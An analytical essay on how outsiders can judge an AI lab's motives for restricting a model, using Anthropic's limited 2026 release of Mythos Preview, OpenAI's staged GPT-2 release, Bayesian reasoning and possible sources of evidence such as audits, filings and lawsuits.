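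| Profit | The customers who pay most | High | Yes | Whatever earns most | Cuts the price and sells to everyone |
| Too little compute | Anyone who pays, up to a limit | High until more chips arrive | Yes | Customers and research compete for it | Moves chips to customers or loses sales |
| A lead to spend on safety | Mostly its own staff | Rarely for sale | Yes, until it stops | Capability research, then safety | Speeds up, if it hasn't stopped yet |
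| A lead to keep | Mostly its own staff | Rarely for sale | Yes | Capability research | Speeds up |

Until a lab stops, the motives in the last two rows, planning to pause and wanting to dominate, give it the same reasons to keep the model private, buy chips, hire researchers and refuse to help competitors. They differ in when the lab wants its lead to be as long as possible, which is on the day it stops if it plans to pause and every day if it wants to dominate.

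Two such labs may look identical all year if each is four months ahead in January and six months ahead at the start of December. If the first then stops and its rivals keep their pace, its lead will shrink to three months by the start of March. The second lab will still be at least six months ahead if it keeps its old pace.

Early preparations for safety work are weak evidence of the first lab's motives. They cost little compared with training a frontier model, and a lab that wanted to dominate might make them anyway to reassure its staff and regulators. If a rival catches up before the planned pause, the first lab loses its lead and may never pause, in which case outsiders won't learn whether it would have paused had it kept the lead.

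## Why a lab's motive is hard to establish

Outsiders still can't tell how much each motive counted in Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview, the model it announced in April 2026, even though the case is unusually well documented. Anthropic published its reasons, some of its plans leaked, officials and rivals offered other explanations, and a version of the model went on general sale two months after the announcement.

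### What Anthropic did with Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of the model on 24 February. Anthropic wrote in the system card, its report on the model's training and tests, that it had first spent 24 hours checking the model's alignment, in case the model damaged the company's own systems. This was the first time it had run such a check before an internal launch. A data leak revealed the model's existence in March, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). On 7 April Anthropic announced the model and said that only selected organisations would get access, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In a footnote to the system card, it wrote that its Responsible Scaling Policy hadn't required it to restrict access.

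The selected organisations joined Project Glasswing to find and repair flaws in important software. Besides Anthropic, the eleven launch partners were Google, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon's cloud business, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorgan Chase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists the prices, along with up to $100 million in free usage and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

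| Date in 2026 | Version | Who could use it | Price per million input / output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Early Mythos Preview | Anthropic's staff | None |
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations | $25 / $125 |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | The public | $10 / $50 |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | Organisations that already had Mythos Preview | $10 / $50 |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 | Vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists | $8 / $40 |

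The public therefore got Fable 5, with its safeguards, nine weeks after the April announcement and fifteen weeks after Anthropic's staff started working with the early Mythos Preview. The public never got Mythos Preview itself. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, said the company had never formally planned to make that version generally available.

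### The security findings

Graham told Axios that Mythos Preview could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities". Anthropic's previous best public model, Opus 4.6, had found about 500 unknown flaws in open-source software. The new model also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In tests, Mythos Preview reproduced a flaw and built a working attack on the first attempt 83.1% of the time. Writing for Anthropic's testing team in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) said this skill at turning flaws into complete attacks was one of the main reasons for the restricted release.

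All of this comes from the company that made the decision, and outsiders could check little of it in April. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* notes that 99% of the bugs the model had found were still unpatched, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. The best independent evidence came from the British government's AI Security Institute. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, called the model a step up from earlier ones. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every step of one of the institute's simulated attacks, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, but it got stuck in another simulation.

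Stanislav Fort of AISLE, which sells AI security tools, first claimed that small open models could do the same work. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he describes taking flaws that Anthropic had showcased, isolating the relevant code and asking eight cheaper models what was wrong with it. All eight found a serious flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. The smallest used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens. On the harder OpenBSD flaw, only one of the eight worked out the whole problem.

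Fort acknowledges that the models didn't have to find the suspicious code among hundreds of thousands of files, and that none of them thought of the trick Mythos Preview used to deliver its FreeBSD attack in 15 separate pieces. After a reader's challenge, Fort gave six models the repaired FreeBSD code three times each. Three reported a flaw every time, and only one correctly reported no flaw every time. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* objects that the models also received hints about what to look for.

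Fort's results are good evidence that a model doesn't have to be at the frontier to recognise a flaw that someone has already isolated. They are much weaker evidence about building attacks, which Cheng and colleagues said had worried Anthropic most. They also can't show that Anthropic was insincere, because the company could have overestimated the danger and withheld the model for the reason it gave.

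### Chips, copying and the share listing

Anthropic's own statements are the best evidence that it lacked the computing power for a general release. In a draft blog post that it accidentally made public, the company called Mythos "a large, compute-intensive model" that was very expensive to run, as The Information reported in *Anthropic’s Success Sparks Server Crunch*. The company said it would have to make the model "much more efficient before any general release". Claude was already becoming less reliable for customers because demand was outgrowing the company's servers.

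This draft is more persuasive than Anthropic's later statements because the company wrote it before anyone was arguing about its motives. But The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model Claude Mythos* reports that the leaked drafts also planned a slow release, starting with a few customers who would test the model's uses in security. Anthropic had both reasons before the public knew the model existed.

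Others then put forward the compute explanation with their own interests in mind. OpenAI told investors that the delay was due to a lack of compute, according to Adepu's *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns*. OpenAI was competing with Anthropic for money and customers, so its claim adds little to the evidence from the leaked draft. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that in late April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to let about 70 more companies use the model. Officials cited security, but some, including Trump's adviser David Sacks, also believed that Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*.

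Anthropic denied that it was short of compute. "Compute is not a constraint," a spokesperson said in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). But the spokesperson was responding to a report about access for more companies, and a lab can have enough chips for 120 organisations without having enough for millions of people. Amodei's denial was more qualified. "I don't think we bought too little compute by any reasonable standard," he said in a Bloomberg interview published in June, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). He said Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth in a year, which is about 1.8-fold a quarter, and its revenue had more than tripled in the first quarter alone. He thought a company in that position could get more compute within a month or two.

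Anthropic was still short of capacity when it released Fable 5. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) reports that subscribers could use Fable under their normal plans only until 22 June. After that, they would have to pay for each use until Anthropic had enough capacity to return the model to those plans. Releasing Mythos Preview to the general public in April would presumably have been harder still, since it cost customers more than twice as much as Fable and may have been correspondingly expensive to run.

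But a lab could restrict such a model without a shortage. Axios reported in April that OpenAI was finishing a similar model and also planned to offer it only to a small set of companies. If Sacks was right that Anthropic's competitors had more chips, OpenAI restricted its model despite having less need to ration it. It may have shared Anthropic's fears or seen how much attention Anthropic was getting.

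The suggestion that Anthropic was guarding against copying has the weakest support. It is mostly an inference from the threat that distillation poses to the labs' business, which Ben Thompson described in Stratechery. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic built Fable 5 to pass suspected distillation requests to a weaker model, so it was certainly considering the threat by June. In April, however, it gave Mythos Preview to Google, one of its closest rivals. A lab whose main aim was to keep a model from its competitors would be very unlikely to do that, although it can watch a few dozen known customers more closely than the public. Quartz (2026) also reports that a small group got around the access restrictions on the day of the announcement, through an outside supplier's systems.

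Commentators also attributed the restriction to Anthropic's upcoming share listing. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, thought that withholding the model could benefit the company in the long run. Two months later, Anthropic released Fable 5 just over a week after filing for the listing, and Fortune noted that timing too. The listing could explain withholding a model in April and releasing one in June equally well, so neither event shows whether it was the motive.

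Anthropic's valuation is a rough test of whether investors paid extra for the mystique of a model too dangerous to sell. In April the company was worth around $380 billion, 20 times the $19 billion in annualised sales it had reached by the end of February. Its next funding round valued it at $965 billion, 20.5 times the $47 billion it reported in May, by the figures in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Investors paid about the same for each dollar of sales, so they don't seem to have added much for the mystique. The publicity may still have helped bring in those sales. According to the summary published with his Bloomberg interview, Amodei said that withholding Mythos had hurt Anthropic commercially, but he gave no figure there.

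Danger and a shortage of chips probably both ruled out a general release in April, and fear of misuse probably determined who got access. The shortage can't explain the remaining restrictions, because Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model at the same price, and anyone can buy Fable 5. Anthropic evidently has enough chips to serve the public, but it still restricts access to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards.

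### OpenAI and GPT-2

OpenAI made a similar decision in February 2019, when it announced the language model GPT-2. At first it published only the smallest version, which had 124 million parameters compared with 1.5 billion in the full version, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. Amodei was then a research leader at OpenAI and co-wrote the GPT-2 paper.

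OpenAI released the model in stages, with larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, while it and outside researchers looked for signs of harm. In August two computer science graduates published their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, so withholding the original after that did little to protect the public.

When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model in November, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, but nobody had found a sizable real campaign that did so. The feared uses became common only years later, with much stronger models. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence campaigns that used its newer systems, and even these campaigns didn't appear to have gained much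 of an audience by using them.

Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, accuses the labs of repeating the same sequence for seven years, "scare, hype, release". That order of events fits both cases, but it also fits a lab that is sincerely worried, which would warn people, give them time to prepare and then release the model. The lack of misuse in 2019 shows that OpenAI overestimated the immediate danger, or that the delay helped a little, but it doesn't show that OpenAI was pretending to be afraid.

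GPT-2 is in some ways an easier case to judge, because two of the explanations for Mythos don't apply. OpenAI was giving the model away for others to run on their own computers, so it wasn't short of chips to serve them, and it had no product price to protect. Critics could still suspect that OpenAI wanted publicity, since it set up a for-profit arm the following month.

### What Bayes' rule says about a restriction

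Bayes' rule is a formula for changing a belief in the light of evidence. Applied to motives, it is

P(motive | act) = P(motive) × P(act | motive) / P(act)

P(motive) is how likely the motive seemed before the act, and P(act | motive) is how likely a lab with that motive would be to act as it did. P(act) is the chance of the act, averaged over all the motives. An act changes our beliefs a lot only if some motives make it much more likely than others.

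The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a lab has just one of three motives, which we initially consider equally likely: preventing misuse, coping with scarce compute, or profit. A lab worried about misuse would restrict a strong new model with probability 0.9, a lab short of compute with probability 0.8, and a lab seeking profit with probability 0.7. If we see the lab restrict such a model, the probability that its motive is preventing misuse rises from 1/3 to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7), or 0.375.

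Now suppose the restrictions stay in place when the lab has plenty of compute and would earn more from a wide release. A lab worried about misuse might well keep them, with a probability of 0.5. The other two would probably lift them, so each has a 0.1 probability of keeping them.

| Motive | At first | After the lab restricts the model | After the limits stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing misuse | 0.333 | 0.375 | 0.750 |
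| Scarce compute | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.133 |
| Profit | 0.333 | 0.292 | 0.117 |

The restriction is very weak evidence of the lab's motive, which is why so much argument about Mythos in April 2026 failed to settle the question. The lab's actions after its circumstances changed are much stronger evidence.

Anthropic's later conduct partly resembles the second observation. The company still limits Mythos 5.2 to vetted users, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, even though the price has fallen by about two-thirds since April. That is strong evidence against scarce compute as the motive, but weaker evidence against profit, because selling a model that helps criminals break into computers could bring lawsuits or another government order to switch it off. If a profit-seeking lab would keep the limits with a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.1, the probability that the motive is preventing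 misuse rises only to 0.56, and the probability that it is profit stays at 0.35.

Leaving out a motive can distort the result even more. Suppose we add a fourth, the wish to stay ahead of rivals, and consider all four equally likely at first. A lab with this motive restricts the model with a probability of 0.8 and keeps the limits with a probability of 0.5. If the table's original figures for the other three motives stay the same, the probability of the misuse motive falls from 0.75 to 0.45, and staying ahead gets 0.40. The 0.75 seemed decisive only because we hadn't considered the fourth motive.

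Even if we could reliably establish that a lab withheld a model because it feared misuse, we would learn little about the chance of a later pause. A lab that fears hackers can keep training at full speed, and Anthropic's staff had already been using Mythos for six weeks when the company told the public that the model was too dangerous to release.

### Why better numbers are hard to get

A lab is made up of many people who may have different motives, but the calculation treats it as having only one. The team that tested Mythos could have feared attacks on power stations, while the engineers worried about overloading the servers and the finance staff thought about the listing. They could all have supported a restricted release for different reasons. If the danger and the shortage of chips would each have been enough to prevent a general release, removing only one would not have changed the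 decision, and the question of which was the real reason has no answer.

People also tend to give the reason that reflects best on them. "Too dangerous" sounds more responsible than "too expensive", and a company loses nothing by saying either. Its rivals have an incentive to give the less flattering reason, so OpenAI's remark to investors deserves as much skepticism as Anthropic's announcement. Executives may give the more flattering reason without lying, because a person with two good reasons for a decision tends to remember the nobler one.

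The reasons can also change while the policy stays the same. Anthropic was short of chips in the spring and has bought many more since. By late April the White House was objecting to wider access, so the list of users no longer reflected Anthropic's wishes alone. An honest explanation in December of why Mythos is restricted may therefore not have been the main reason in April.

The facts that would establish a lab's motive are mostly private. Outsiders would need to know how many chips Anthropic had free in April, what its executives wrote to each other and what it expected to earn from a general release. Some secrecy is justified, as with the unpatched bugs, but a lab can also use a good reason for secrecy to hide an embarrassing fact. Even invited investigators may be unable to publish what they find, as METR's experience with Anthropic's redactions shows.

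### Evidence that could separate the motives

A lab's financial sacrifice can signal concern for safety, but to judge its size, outsiders need to know what the lab could otherwise have earned. Anthropic apparently lost sales by withholding Mythos, but if it lacked the chips to serve those customers, it couldn't have made most of those sales anyway. The $100 million in free usage is valued at Anthropic's prices. Providing it may have cost the company far less, and it introduced Anthropic's best model to some of the richest customers in the world.

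A lab can make its reasons easier to test by saying in advance what would change its mind. *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI*, a 2023 post, asks labs to name specific, verifiable observations that would make them consider stopping. A lab could do the same for a restriction, for example by promising to release a model once its safeguards had resisted a set number of expert attacks. Outsiders could then see whether it kept to the condition when it had a commercial reason to release early or late.

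Anthropic did something like this in April, when it said it would try out new safeguards on a less powerful Opus model before offering Mythos-class models widely. In June it released Fable 5 with safeguards. This fits its stated reason fairly well, but it had set no measurable standard for the safeguards, and the model had become much cheaper in the same two months. A binding commitment with a clear condition would have been better evidence, provided it was hard to withdraw, unlike Anthropic's earlier promise to pause. Even that would show only what the lab was prepared to do, not whether it made the promise out of caution or to please regulators.

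An auditor could test the shortage explanation with cluster usage logs, which would show whether a lab had enough idle chips to serve a new model. The logs wouldn't show whether the shortage was unavoidable. A lab that gives most of its chips to training the next model will run short of them for customers, so an auditor who sees full clusters would still have to ask why the lab divided its chips that way.

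Embedded evaluators could read the internal test results and discussions before a decision and compare them with the announcement afterwards. They could notice if a company called a model dangerous in public but discussed only its price in private. However, they can't observe motives directly, and staff who know that evaluators are reading may move the frank discussion elsewhere. The public would also learn little from the findings unless the evaluators had a right to publish them.

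Court cases can bring out documents that a company would never have volunteered. After Elon Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, OpenAI published some of its founders' old emails in its defence. In one from 2016, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy in the meantime "for recruitment purposes". The public had generally taken OpenAI's early openness for idealism, and the email showed that it had a practical motive too. But this came out eight years later, and OpenAI chose which emails to publish. A court can force a company to hand over more, but only documents relevant to the case, and a lab's reasons for withholding a model may never be at issue in one.

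Share-offering filings come sooner, and a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors in them. They are most useful for tracing money and contracts. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, notes that SpaceX's prospectus records a deal to supply Anthropic with computing capacity for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. A researcher could use such entries to estimate when Anthropic's computing shortage eased. The filings have gaps, though. A deal between Anthropic and the cloud company CoreWeave, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, appears in a CoreWeave press release but in none of its filings with the financial regulator. A company also only has to disclose in a prospectus what could affect investors' money, so it can leave out some of its reasons for restricting a product.

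The most convincing case would combine several of these kinds of evidence. Suppose the records showed idle chips, the filings showed that a wide release would have been profitable, and an evaluator confirmed that staff had kept the limits because the safeguards failed a test. Scarce compute and short-term profit would then be very poor explanations for the limits. A wish to dominate the field would be harder to rule out, because a lab with that aim could also give up a year's profit.

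### When rules matter more than motives

Outsiders need to know a lab's motive mainly when the lab is free to choose. Anthropic disagreed with the government's export order in June but complied within hours by switching off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Outsiders could have predicted this without knowing what its executives wanted.

A law could make a pause more likely even if we never learn a lab's motives. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab that sincerely intends to pause at a dangerous point has a 60% chance of doing so, and one that only says it will has a 10% chance. If we think there is a 50% chance the lab is sincere, we should put the chance of a pause at 35%. Years of investigation might raise our confidence in its sincerity to 75%, which would raise our estimate to 47.5%. A law requiring the pause, if labs obeyed it nine times out of ten, would make the chance 90% whatever their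 motives.

Such a law needs a clear trigger and inspectors who can tell whether a lab has complied, and neither exists yet for a pause in training. A lab's motives would still matter for decisions the law left to the lab, such as how hard it looked for dangerous behaviour in its own models and how quickly it reported what it found. They would also matter before the law passed, because legislators rely on the labs for much of what they know about the danger.
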